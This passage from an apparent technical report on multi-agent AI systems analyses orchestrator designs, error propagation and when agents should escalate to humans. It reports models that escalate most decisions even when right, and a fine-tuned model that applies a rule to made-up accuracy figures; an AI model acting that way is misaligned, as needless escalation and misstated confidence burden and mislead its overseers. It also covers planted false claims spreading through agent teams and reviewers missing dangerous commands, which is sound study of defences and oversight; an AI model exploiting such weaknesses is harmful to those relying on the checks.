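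The 45% threshold is therefore a reasonable cue to test a single agent first, but a poor basis for choosing a design. In the table, centralized teams lost 19.2% on terminal tasks, even though a single agent scored well below 45% there. Decentralized teams gained 5.6% on workplace tasks, where a single agent scored well above 45%.

### How well the equation chooses a design

Kim and colleagues' paper reports that their predictive model identifies the best of five designs for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a rule that uses only the language model's capability. Their January 2026 blog post states the result more broadly, as 87% of unseen tasks.

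Each held-out configuration came from a benchmark whose other configurations had been used to fit the equation, so it didn't test the equation on a new kind of task. Each of the six benchmarks has a different number of tools, so the tool count alone was enough to identify the benchmark. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that predicting success rates on a benchmark left out entirely is much harder.

In further tests on three newer models, all on web browsing, the equation incorrectly predicted each time that the hybrid design would perform best.

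| Model | One agent | Centralized | Decentralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 48% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 44% | 50% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% | 40% | 40% |

With GPT-5.2, following the recommendation would have been worse than using one agent. The best team beat the single agent in all three cases, but whether that team used an orchestrator or debate depended on the model.

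The equation's R² was 0.373 on held-out data, so it accounted for about 37% of the variation in success rates. A version that used only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360. Adding measures of overhead, message traffic, redundancy and error amplification, with their interactions, raised R² by only 0.013.

This may reflect the measurements more than coordination itself. For each measure, Kim and colleagues calculated one average per design and used it for every benchmark. The equation therefore includes the average overhead of centralized teams, but not the overhead of a particular team on a particular kind of task.

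### What the factors of 17.2 and 4.4 measure

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These factors are estimates, based on the tokens in the traces, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They do not mean that independent teams give 17 times as many wrong answers or that an orchestrator prevents three quarters of them, and neither claim is true.

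The number of wrong answers could not have grown that much. Single agents failed on 53% of tasks in the four original benchmarks, so even a team that failed every time would have failed only 1.9 times as often. The last column below is calculated from the success rates.

| Design | Factor estimated from traces | Success rate | Failures relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
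| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralized | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failures at about 1.1 to 1.3, perhaps because they averaged it differently. Either way, the designs differ far less in failures than in their factors. Decentralized teams had a higher factor than centralized ones but also a slightly higher success rate. In the regression, the factor by itself had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.658).

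The independent team is also a weak baseline, because its aggregator only joined the workers' outputs. Its poor results show that a team should compare its workers' outputs, but an orchestrator is only one way to do that.

The study's error counts are better evidence for an orchestrator. The rate of logical contradictions was 9.1% in centralized teams, 11.5% in decentralized teams and 16.8% in independent ones. Agents left out information that the team had already established at rates of 8.3%, 11.2% and 24.1%, respectively. Orchestrators seem to catch contradictions and omissions, but on most tasks this did not make the team more successful than a single agent.

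### Why a checking hub can help

Suppose a task has n parts, one worker does each part, and the result is wrong if any part is wrong. If each worker makes an error with probability p, independently of the others, then:

chance of failure without a check = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Now put an orchestrator at the hub of the team, where every part passes through it. If it finds and fixes a share d of the errors, each part is still wrong with probability p(1 − d), so:

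chance of failure with a check = 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

With four parts, each with a 10% error rate, and a hub that catches 75% of errors, the chance of failure falls from 34.4% to 9.6%, because the hub stops small errors before they combine. The benefit depends heavily on d, the share of errors the hub catches. If d were only 25%, the chance of failure would be 26.8%, and a low d is quite likely when the hub and the workers run on similar models that make the same mistakes.

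The formula assumes that errors are independent. If a single ambiguous instruction caused all of them, the four parts would be wrong together in 10% of tasks, and the hub could improve the result by at most 10 percentage points. If the hub had written the instruction, it might not notice the errors.

The formula also leaves out false rejections. Suppose the hub rewrites the parts it rejects, fixing the wrong ones but spoiling the correct ones. If it rejects a share f of correct parts, the check helps only when:

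p × d > (1 − p) × f

In the example, f has to be below 8.3%. Because 90% of the parts are already correct, even a small rate of false rejections affects many of them. An f of 5% raises the chance of failure from 9.6% to 25.2%, which removes more than half the benefit. The judge in Yang and colleagues' trivia test had this problem, overturning more correct votes than wrong ones.

Sending a rejected part back to its worker is safer. If the worker redoes it with the usual 10% error rate and nobody checks it again, the chance of failure is 14.0% at the same 5% false rejection rate. The hub would send back about one part for every two tasks, so the extra work is small.

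A test program or a separate reviewer with the same detection rate would provide the same benefit, because nothing in this calculation requires the hub to plan the work or give orders. An orchestrator adds a single place that every part passes through, which makes it convenient to check everything but also lets the orchestrator's own mistakes reach every agent.

### When the hub spreads the error

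If an orchestrator wrongly tells every agent that the shop's 30-day refund period starts at payment, all of them may refuse valid refunds. They will also agree with each other, so there will be no visible conflict. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how far one false claim spreads through teams of agents built with six popular frameworks. They put an outdated notice about a move to a new data source into one agent's instructions and counted how many agents relied on it.

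When the claim began with the first agent in the workflow, it reached every agent in five of the six frameworks and 89.2% of agents in the sixth. It spread through chains of agents, teams with a central hub, and teams in which everyone read the same conversation. Some teams had an agent assigned to review the work, but this did not reliably stop the claim.

In the two frameworks with a hub, Xie and colleagues also compared different starting points.

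| Framework | Claim starts at the hub | Claim starts at a worker |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |

This is evidence both for and against central control. The hub kept a worker's error from spreading, as the formula for a checking hub suggests, but it passed its own error to the whole team.

The hub may explain less of the low rates than it appears to. These teams had four agents, so if the rate is the share of agents that relied on the claim, it would be 25% even when only the worker given the claim relied on it. In many runs, then, even that worker must not have used the claim, perhaps because the hub never called on that worker. And because the researchers wrote the claim into the worker's instructions, the worker had more reason to follow it than to follow another agent's mistake.

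A simple model from the paper shows why the starting point matters so much. If an agent hears a claim from k agents that already believe it, and each has a chance β of persuading it, then:

chance of adopting the claim in one round = 1 − (1 − β)ᵏ

The researchers estimated β using a meaningless codeword in teams of five. It was 0.67 in the centralized team, where workers hear only from the hub. If the hub repeats the codeword, a worker has a 67% chance of adopting it within one round and an 89% chance within two. If the hub doesn't repeat it, the chance is zero. In the decentralized team β was lower, at 0.37, but an agent whose four teammates all repeat the codeword has an 84% chance of adopting it in one round.

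Xie and colleagues also derive a warning sign for designers, based on how strongly the team's connections feed messages back to earlier agents, but its absence does not show that a design is safe. A one-way chain has no such feedback, so the formula predicts no early growth, yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents in their chain.

Their results on stopping errors are more useful. They built a program that splits each message into separate claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and blocks any that contradict those. In its strictest mode, which also verified every uncertain claim, the program kept the planted claim out of the final result in 94% of runs. When the researchers removed the blocking step but kept the checks, the rate fell to 3.1%, about the same as with no defence (2.2%), although the checks still used nearly five times as many tokens. Detecting a doubtful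 claim therefore helps very little if the orchestrator lets the work continue.

Checking everything was also unnecessary. A mode that verified uncertain claims only when they came from influential agents, such as those that combine results or make final decisions, kept the false claim out in 93% of runs and used about half as many tokens per usable result as the strictest mode. The false claims may have been easier to verify than most, since the researchers had built a knowledge base to check them against. But if a team can run only a few checks, the orchestrator's own statements are a good choice.

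### Later comparisons

Several newer studies test parts of Kim and colleagues' experiment, though none repeats it exactly. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* sets up a comparison for agents that talk to customers and counts the tokens produced by all the agents in a team, which matches budgets more strictly than limiting the number of steps. It also summarizes earlier comparisons with matched budgets, which mostly favour simple methods. In one, a single agent was best or tied for best at every thinking budget except the smallest. In another, automatically designed teams cost up to ten times as much as taking the most common of five answers from one model, and mostly did worse.

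An orchestrator seems to help most when a problem requires a view of the whole system. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) compared three designs on nine production problems, with ten runs of each. A single agent and a team of equals each succeeded in 93% of runs, and a team with an orchestrator succeeded in 87%. All three solved the five ordinary problems every time. In the last problem, the clockwise route through the factory's transport network was blocked, so a part had to go counterclockwise. The orchestrator could see the whole network and solved this problem in all ten runs. The team of equals had to pass the information from agent to agent and solved it in five.

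Judging by the overall figures, the orchestrator succeeded in only about 60% of runs on the three remaining problems, at least two of which involved assembly equipment that failed without reporting a fault. So it did best when the difficulty was in how the parts fitted together, and worst when an individual machine gave misleading information. But with ten runs per problem, this pattern could easily change in a larger test.

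The quality of the orchestrator also matters. In *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026), a model trained to orchestrate did much better than either the best single agent or a set of workers running in parallel. It also did considerably better than an untrained planner and a leading general-purpose model in the same role. Most of the evidence above comes from general-purpose models prompted to coordinate, so it may underestimate what a trained orchestrator could do.

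A stronger model may help less in the orchestrator than in the workers. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models from the same company on web browsing, a weak orchestrator with strong workers beat the reverse for all three companies, by two to five points. Those margins are small for 100 tasks, but they don't support the common plan of saving money by putting an expensive model in charge of cheap ones. Five of the six mixed teams also had lower success than teams where every agent used the strong model, by a wide margin for OpenAI's and Google's models, and the sixth nearly tied.

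Researchers have also tried to explain these patterns theoretically. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) derives conditions under which a team with a limited budget outperforms its individual members, and predicts smaller gains as a hierarchy approaches its best possible performance. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, proves theorems about how the connections between agents affect the growth of errors. Both papers compare their predictions with published results such as Kim and colleagues', so their agreement with the 45% threshold does not independently confirm it.

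## Deciding when to escalate to a human

When an orchestrator is uncertain which agent is right, it can act on its best guess or ask a person. Asking takes time and effort, and the person may be wrong too, so it makes sense only if it prevents enough expected harm.

### The basic rule

Suppose the system's answer is right with probability p, an error costs C, a human review costs H, and the reviewer errs with probability e. If the system acts alone, its expected loss is (1 − p)C. If it escalates, the expected loss is H + eC, because the reviewer's mistakes also cost C. Escalation is better when:

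(1 − p)C > H + eC

Dividing by C and rearranging gives a threshold for p:

p < 1 − e − H/C

In the refund dispute, C is $200. If a review costs $8 in staff time and reviewers are wrong 5% of the time, the threshold is 1 − 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.91. An orchestrator with an 85% chance of being right would lose an average of $30 by acting and $18 by asking a reviewer, so it should ask. With a 95% chance, it would lose an average of $10 by acting, so it should act.

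With the same reviewer, a yes-or-no question isn't worth reviewing when an error costs less than about $18. The system can always pick the likelier answer, so p is at least 0.5, and below that cost the threshold for review is less than 0.5.

The rule also applies when agents agree. In the earlier example, two agents are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the answers they agree on are right 94.1% of the time, which is above the 0.91 threshold, so the team can act. If one agent repeats the other's answer in half the cases, the answers they agree on are right only 85.7% of the time, so even those answers should go to a person.

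### How harm, delay and calibration move the threshold

If the shop can undo a mistake, C is only the cost of undoing it. If correcting a wrong refusal the next day costs $20, the threshold is 0.55. For a permanent mistake that costs $2,000, it is 0.946. A larger C can't push the threshold above 1 − e, or 0.95 here, because a system that is right more often than that makes fewer mistakes than the reviewer. More careful review would raise this limit. For example, using two reviewers who together cost $16 and err 1% of the time would raise the threshold for the $2,000 mistake to 0.982.

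Delay lowers the threshold. If waiting for an answer costs D, it becomes:

1 − e − (H + D)/C

Suppose the reviewer finishes a case every two hours, and each hour of waiting costs the shop $1 in goodwill. A case that joins an empty queue waits about two hours, which gives a threshold of 0.90, while one that joins nine others waits about 20 hours, which lowers the threshold to 0.81. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar rule for an expert who is always right, and also counts the extra wait that each new case causes for later ones. In its test on medical exam questions, allowing for the queue made no difference when the expert kept up with requests, but was essential for keeping costs low once requests piled up.

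Both calculations need an accurate p. An agent is calibrated if the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. An agent that overstates its chance of being right by ten points escalates only when the real chance is below 81%, instead of 91%. One that understates it by ten points escalates everything, because it gives even a certain answer only 90% confidence. If the bias is steady, a designer can correct it using past cases. For example, if answers given with 95% confidence were right 85% of the time, the system should use 85% as p.

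### Five kinds of trigger

Decisions in a fixed category always go to a person, however confident the agents are. Under the $150 limit that agent B added to the shop's software, the $200 refund would go to a person even if both agents agreed on it. Fixed categories suit decisions that could cause permanent harm, and decisions where errors are so rare that nobody can estimate their probability, p.

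Lack of authority is a reason to escalate even when p is high. The orchestrator might estimate a 95% chance that the shop would count the 30 days from delivery, but the shop has to make that choice. One answer can also settle many cases, which lowers the cost of asking. If 20 refunds depend on the same question, an $8 answer costs $0.40 per refund.

It follows directly from the basic rule that low confidence should trigger escalation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests escalating when confidence is below 0.9 for a medical agent and below 0.5 for one that summarizes content. If reviewers err 5% of the time, a threshold of 0.9 is right when an error costs 20 times as much as a review, and 0.5 is right when it costs about 2.2 times as much. Many medical errors surely cost more than 20 reviews, so a designer should work out the costs before adopting a threshold.

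Repeated failure can also trigger escalation. In *Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation* (2025), specialist agents discuss conflicts between a patient's treatments for a set number of rounds, after which they tend to repeat themselves. If they still disagree, a mediator agent proposes a consensus. A designer could bring in a person at that point. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls fixed limits such as 20 attempts brittle, because a task that needs 50 attempts escalates too early and a stuck task that should take five escalates too late. The guide suggests escalating when a checker's score has not improved over the last 20% of the task's attempt budget.

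The remaining trigger is disagreement that the agents cannot resolve, but this can be too common to use alone. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) had five agents decide whether to keep or remove 1,000 items from a hate-speech dataset. The agents ran on the same model, GPT-5.4-Nano, but each had a different priority, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. They split three to two on 762 items, so escalating every such split would have sent about three quarters of the items to people.

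The researchers also measured how similar the agents' written reasons were, then compared the results with how much human annotators had disagreed about each item.

| Agents' votes | Agents' reasons | Items | Average human disagreement (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least four agree | Different | 197 | 0.34 |
| At least four agree | Similar | 41 | 0.59 |
| Three to two | Different | 635 | 0.73 |
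| Three to two | Similar | 127 | 0.81 |

People disagreed most about items on which the agents gave similar reasons for opposite decisions. Combining the agents' votes and reasons identified the quarter of items that people disputed most with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for votes alone and 0.61 for one agent's stated confidence. When all five agents had the same prompt, the combination was no better than measuring only how much the reasons differed. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) turns the same four patterns into explicit rules for when to decide, inquire further or escalate.

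However, if people disagree about an item, one reviewer may be no more reliable than the agents. This makes e high in the basic rule, which is a reason not to escalate. The better reason to involve a person is authority, because the platform has to decide for itself how much offensive speech it will allow.

### A rule that combines agreement and confidence

Wu (2025), in *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture*, gives a rule for a system that diagnoses faults in rotating machinery. A conventional classifier makes a diagnosis, and a language model makes another after reading the measurements and charts. The rule uses a minimum confidence θ and a minimum gap in confidence Δ:

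- If the diagnoses match and the higher confidence is at least θ, the system accepts them.
- If they differ, the system accepts the language model's diagnosis when its confidence is at least θ and exceeds the classifier's by at least Δ.
- Otherwise the system abstains, and the case goes to manual review or waits for more data.

In the refund example, the support agent takes the language model's place, with θ = 0.91 and Δ = 0.2. If the support agent is 95% confident in paying and the policy agent is 60% confident in refusing, the shop pays. If they are 93% and 80% confident, the 13-point gap is too small and the case goes to a person. The case also goes to a person if the policy agent is 99% confident and the support agent is 60% confident, because only the support agent can overrule the other under this rule.

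Wu's full system was right 95.7% of the time, compared with 67.1% for the classifier alone, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of adding a language model. The language model also sees the classifier's diagnosis and confidence before it answers, so some of their agreement may come from copying. When agents disagree, a designer could check how often the more confident agent was right in past disputes with a similar gap in confidence, and compare that rate with the basic rule's threshold.

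### How eight models chose between acting and escalating

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested how language models make this choice about their own answers. Its version of the rule counts the human's answer as correct by definition, so e is zero and the threshold is 1 − H/C.

The four main tasks came from records of human decisions. The models had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve an application, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment as toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher. The prompt usually included a hint about how accurate a simple prediction would be, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. After making its prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate.

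For each model, the researchers fitted a line to the escalation rates at different levels of accuracy. They used it to find the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time, which they call the model's implicit threshold.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
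| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% |

According to the fitted line, a model with a threshold over 100% would escalate most of its decisions even if it were always right. Model size did not predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini escalated less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

The prompts gave no costs, and each threshold up to 100% would be right for some combination of costs, so these differences are not mistakes in themselves. But they matter to anyone who deploys the models. GPT-5-nano happens to match the refund threshold of 0.91. GPT-5-mini would often act on an answer with a 60% chance of being right, which has an expected loss of $80, when asking would cost $18. A team that swapped one model for the other could see its escalations rise or fall sharply with the same prompt.

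The researchers also removed the hints and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The models' average accuracy was 75–80%, but the inferred estimates ranged from 76% to 97%. The models were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. A designer therefore needs to check calibration separately for each kind of decision. The inferred estimates are less certain than the thresholds, because the method assumes that removing the hint changes a model's estimate of its accuracy but not its willingness to act.

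On a fifth task, moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, the six models tested escalated 68–98% of cases with a hint and 71–100% without one. Whether they escalate seems to depend on the kind of question as well as on the chance of being right.

### Stating the costs and training the model

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that a wrong action was four times as bad as an escalation. At that ratio, a model should act only if its action is more than 75% likely to be right. The table shows how often each model chose correctly between acting and escalating.

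| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

According to the paper's introduction, stating the costs alone has no effect. That fits Qwen's results, but GPT-5-mini gained 11 points. Both models did best when given the costs and room to reason about them. Reasoning alone made Qwen's predictions more accurate, but Qwen also escalated less and so acted too often.

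Training helped most. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples showing how to take the accuracy from the hint, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of escalating. The model then chose correctly in nearly every test, including all those on film ratings, which it had not seen in training.

When the researchers removed the hint, accuracy fell to about 84% on the two tasks they checked. The model still did the arithmetic correctly but used a made-up accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. When errors were weighted four times as heavily as escalations, it made the right choice in only 48–68% of cases. The training had taught it to apply the rule but not to judge how likely it was to be right. A few lines of ordinary code can apply the rule without any training, so designers would do better to work on estimating p.

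### Escalating before the answer is finished

In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) studies a small model that estimates its chance of success while it is still writing. If the estimate falls too low, the model stops and hands the task to a stronger model rather than a person.

The estimate uses Bayes' rule. After each new signal, such as how uncertain the model is about its next token:

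new odds of success = old odds × (chance of the signal in successful runs / chance of the signal in failed runs)

A model that starts with a 60% chance of success has odds of 1.5. A signal twice as common in failed runs as in successful ones halves the odds to 0.75, or a 43% chance. Another such signal lowers the chance to 27%. The designer has to estimate these ratios from past runs with known outcomes, because a model can show little uncertainty and still be wrong.

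At the last step, the model should escalate if its estimated probability that its own answer is right is below q − γ/L, where q is the stronger model's chance of being right, γ is the penalty for handing over and L is the penalty for a wrong answer. This is the basic rule with q = 1 − e. Stopping before the last step saves computing time but gives up further evidence. In Shaikh's main simulation, the penalty for each extra token was so small that the best threshold stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last step, when it jumped to 0.75.

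The simulation also shows why calibration matters. As Shaikh raised the share of failures that looked like successes from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. Escalations also fell, from 47% to 37% of cases, even though the system needed more human help.

In a small test with real models on 257 programming tasks, the small model solved 62.3% alone and the stronger one 80.9%. Handing 37% of the tasks to the stronger model partway through an answer let the pair solve 74.7% with about as many tokens as the small model used alone. Waiting for a full answer before deciding whether to hand over gave similar accuracy but took about 41% more tokens than the small model alone. The test counted tokens from both models equally, although the stronger model's tokens take more computing. It also used a constant threshold instead of the changing thresholds that the theory recommends.

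The final threshold also applies when the reviewer is a person, and it still helps to gather evidence that is easy to get before deciding. The test suggests measuring the reviewer's error rate, e, on escalated cases, because the stronger model solved 80.9% of all tasks but only 55.7% of those the small model had failed. Human reviewers may also do worse on disputed cases than on ordinary ones. If they were wrong on 25% of disputed refunds, the threshold would be 0.71 instead of 0.91.

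Stopping early helps less when a conflict goes to a human, because the work may have to wait for that person anyway and the tokens saved matter little compared with the person's time.

### Learning to defer

These studies build on older research. Shaikh cites Chow's 1970 work on when a pattern-recognition system should decline to answer. In learning to defer, a system learns when to pass a case to an expert. Saketos and colleagues trace this approach to papers by Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020). *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) defines the expert as a person or another model, and treats asking as worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measure how general-purpose models defer without special training, and Shaikh moves the decision from before or after an answer to partway through it.

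Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that when asking has no downside, the best rule is to defer whenever the person is more likely than the model to be right. This is the basic rule with H = 0, except that p and e can differ from case to case, so the program that decides has to identify the cases where the person does better. They prove that this gets harder as the person's expertise grows, and becomes impossible when the person relies on information the program doesn't have.

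An orchestrator can't always tell when a human would judge a case better. For example, a shop manager may have promised a customer over the phone an extra week to request a refund. If nobody recorded the promise, the request looks to the orchestrator like any other late one. A fixed rule can help, such as sending the manager every case in which a customer mentions a promise.

### Fixed rules or learned thresholds

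A manager can read a rule such as "refunds over $150 go to a person", predict which cases it will affect, and check afterwards that the software followed it. The drawback is that some reviews cost more than the mistakes they prevent. If the agents are right on 97% of $200 refunds, acting without review would lose an average of $6 per refund, while sending one to a person would cost an average of $18.

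In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small trained statistical model could reduce this waste in content moderation. The statistical model predicted whether a language model's decision was right, using token probabilities, stated confidence, and flags for missing evidence or an unclear policy. They compared it with simpler rules that escalated when a single measure of uncertainty passed a tuned cut-off.

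With GPT-4o-mini on about 900 text decisions, the best simple rule escalated 331 cases and the learned rule escalated 148. The paper's accuracy scores imply that about 70% of the learned rule's escalations were real errors, compared with about 35% of the simple rule's. The learned rule caught only slightly fewer of the 150 errors, about 105 compared with about 117 for the simple rule.

The paper reports that costs fell from $132 to $38, but its formula counts some of the savings twice. When a reviewer catches an error, the formula removes it from the missed errors and then subtracts its cost again. If each review and each missed error counts once, the learned rule costs roughly $120, which is far less than the simple rule's $200 or more but only slightly less than the $127 cost of trusting every answer without review. A review in this test cost 64% as much as an error, so reviews saved money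 only if more than 64% of the escalated answers were wrong.

The results also varied between models. With Qwen3-14B, the learned rule triggered 205 reviews of text, compared with 84 for the best simple rule. On videos, it saved little or nothing for the open-weight models. It also needed labelled training data, about 3,500 examples for the text task.

Another problem with learned thresholds, as Saketos and colleagues point out, is that the system gets feedback on an answer only if a person reviews it. Suppose the first three reviewed answers of some kind happen to be right, though the true accuracy is 80%. A simple estimate puts the accuracy at 100%, so the system stops escalating those answers and gets no further reviews that could correct the estimate. Their algorithm uses a cautious lower estimate that accounts for how few answers people have reviewed. Always escalating a fixed category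 of cases avoids this problem because a person keeps reviewing them.

A system can combine the two approaches, using fixed categories for questions of authority and permanent harm and a learned estimate of p for the rest. Shaikh recommends keeping that estimate separate from the threshold and warns against training a system to make the whole decision in one step. With the two separate, if the price of a review rises from $8 to $12, the shop only has to recalculate the threshold, which drops from 0.91 to 0.89. An auditor can also use a log of both numbers to see why each case did or did not go to a person. To check that the estimate stays accurate, the shop could review a random 5% of the answers that the system would otherwise accept, at an average of $0.40 per accepted answer.

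## Running the human's part: requests, workload and authority

The calculations above assumed a reviewer who is wrong 5% of the time and costs $8 a case. Whether a real reviewer matches those figures depends on what the request contains, how many other requests are waiting, and whether the reviewer has the authority to answer it.

### Writing the escalation request

In the refund dispute, "Approve $200 refund? Yes/No" is about the worst request the orchestrator could send. If the manager clicked yes, this customer would be paid, but the agents would still have no rule for when the 30 days begin, so the same dispute would come back with the next late delivery. The request also omits both dates, so the manager would have to look them up or would click yes without checking.

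A better request states the question that the agents could not settle and includes enough evidence that the manager doesn't need to open the trace. Suppose the customer paid on May 1, received the machine on May 10 and asked for the refund on June 5.

| Part of the request | What the shop manager reads |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Does the 30-day refund period start on the day of payment or the day of delivery? |
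| Options | A. Delivery, so the shop pays this refund. B. Payment, so the shop refuses it. C. Pay this customer as an exception and leave the general question open. |
| Support agent's claim | Pay. The delivery record shows that the machine arrived on May 10, 26 days before the request. |
| Policy agent's claim | Refuse. The payment record shows May 1, 35 days before the request, and the terms allow refunds "within 30 days". |
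| Already checked | The orchestrator read both records, and the agents agree on the dates. It found nothing in the shop's instructions or past rulings about when the period starts. |
| Not checked | Whether anyone on the staff promised the customer extra time. |
| What the shop can undo | It can reverse a refusal later for about $20. It probably can't recover a payment. |
| Other cases affected | A or B would also settle 19 other refunds now on hold. |
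| Deadline | 5 p.m. on June 6 |
| If nobody answers | The payment stays on hold, the customer hears that the decision needs another day, and the request goes to the deputy manager. |

The request contains no recommendation because the orchestrator has no evidence about what the shop meant. When it does have a recommendation, it could wait to show it until the manager has chosen, so that the manager doesn't simply agree.

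Someone with authority should choose the default in advance, because it is also a decision. If the default were "refuse", the system would turn away every such customer while the manager was on holiday. Holding the payment works here because a day's delay does little harm, but it would not work for the power grid described earlier.

### How many requests one person can handle

Suppose a company's agents handle 2,000 tasks a day, 15% of them produce a conflict, and the orchestrator settles 90% of those conflicts. That leaves 30 requests a day for a person (2,000 × 0.15 × 0.10), or three hours of work at six minutes each.

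| Share settled by the orchestrator | Requests per day | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 30 | 3 |
| 80% | 60 | 6 |
| 70% | 90 | 9 |

A fall from 90% to 80% doubles the person's work, because the share left over rises from 10% to 20%. A reviewer with four hours a day for requests can answer 40. If 60 arrive each day, the backlog grows by 20 a day and reaches 100 after a five-day week. By then many deadlines have passed, and the defaults apply in cases that the manager was supposed to decide.

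Better detection also adds work for the person. If a new check finds conflicts in 20% of tasks instead of 15%, the person gets 40 requests a day instead of 30, even though the orchestrator is as good as before. A designer could reduce the requests by letting the orchestrator rule on more cases, but those rulings can be wrong. If the orchestrator errs in 10% of the 270 conflicts it settles each day at the 15% rate, it makes 27 wrong rulings that no person sees.

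Six minutes covers only the review. If the manager needs another five minutes to get back into other work, 30 separate interruptions take an extra two and a half hours. Answering requests in six batches of five would cut that to half an hour, but in an eight-hour day a request could wait up to 80 minutes for the next batch.

Some indirect evidence suggests that interruptions slow people down. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a setting in the company's coding agent that replaces most requests for the user's approval with a classifier that screens each action. Among business customers, users of this setting delivered about 25% more code changes. However, they chose the setting themselves and may already have been more productive.

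### How carefully people review what agents propose

Automation bias and approval fatigue can make a reviewer useless. Automation bias is a tendency to trust a machine's output more than the evidence justifies. Approval fatigue, a term used in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, means that people who approve prompt after prompt stop paying attention to what they approve.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests to run a command. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured.

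The testers blocked the dangerous command in only 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user would. The difference between early and late prompts may also be partly due to who reached the fiftieth prompt, since people who click quickly get there sooner. The experiment can't distinguish automation bias from fatigue, because a tester who approved the command may have read it and trusted the agent, or may not have read it at all.

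The overlap in what the two missed worries me more than the 13.6%, because a person meant to catch what the machine misses may do worst on those cases. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of them, or about 5%. If people were as likely to catch those as any others, they would have caught about 16. Adding such a reviewer after the classifier would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

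In the refund case, this can make review worse than no review. An orchestrator with an 85% chance of being right loses an average of $30 by acting alone. Suppose the reviewer sees its recommendation, never overturns a correct one, and catches 13.6% of the wrong ones. About 13% of the decisions are still wrong, for an average loss of $26, and the $8 review brings the total to $34. The reviewer has to catch at least 27% of the wrong recommendations for the review to cover its cost.

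Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. People may pay more attention to a few substantial requests than to many small ones, but this gap is weak evidence that the format of a request makes them more careful. Rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to refine it, and users may have stronger opinions about plans than about commands.

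Usage data show that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The researchers interpret this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. This is reasonable, although they note that experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which would need more correction.

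The agent also stops itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The table shows its most common reasons for stopping.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
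| To get missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only about one stop in nine was a plain request for approval. In many of the others, the agent asked for something only the user could supply, as in the refund request. A language model classified the reasons for stopping, and the figures don't show whether the questions were necessary.

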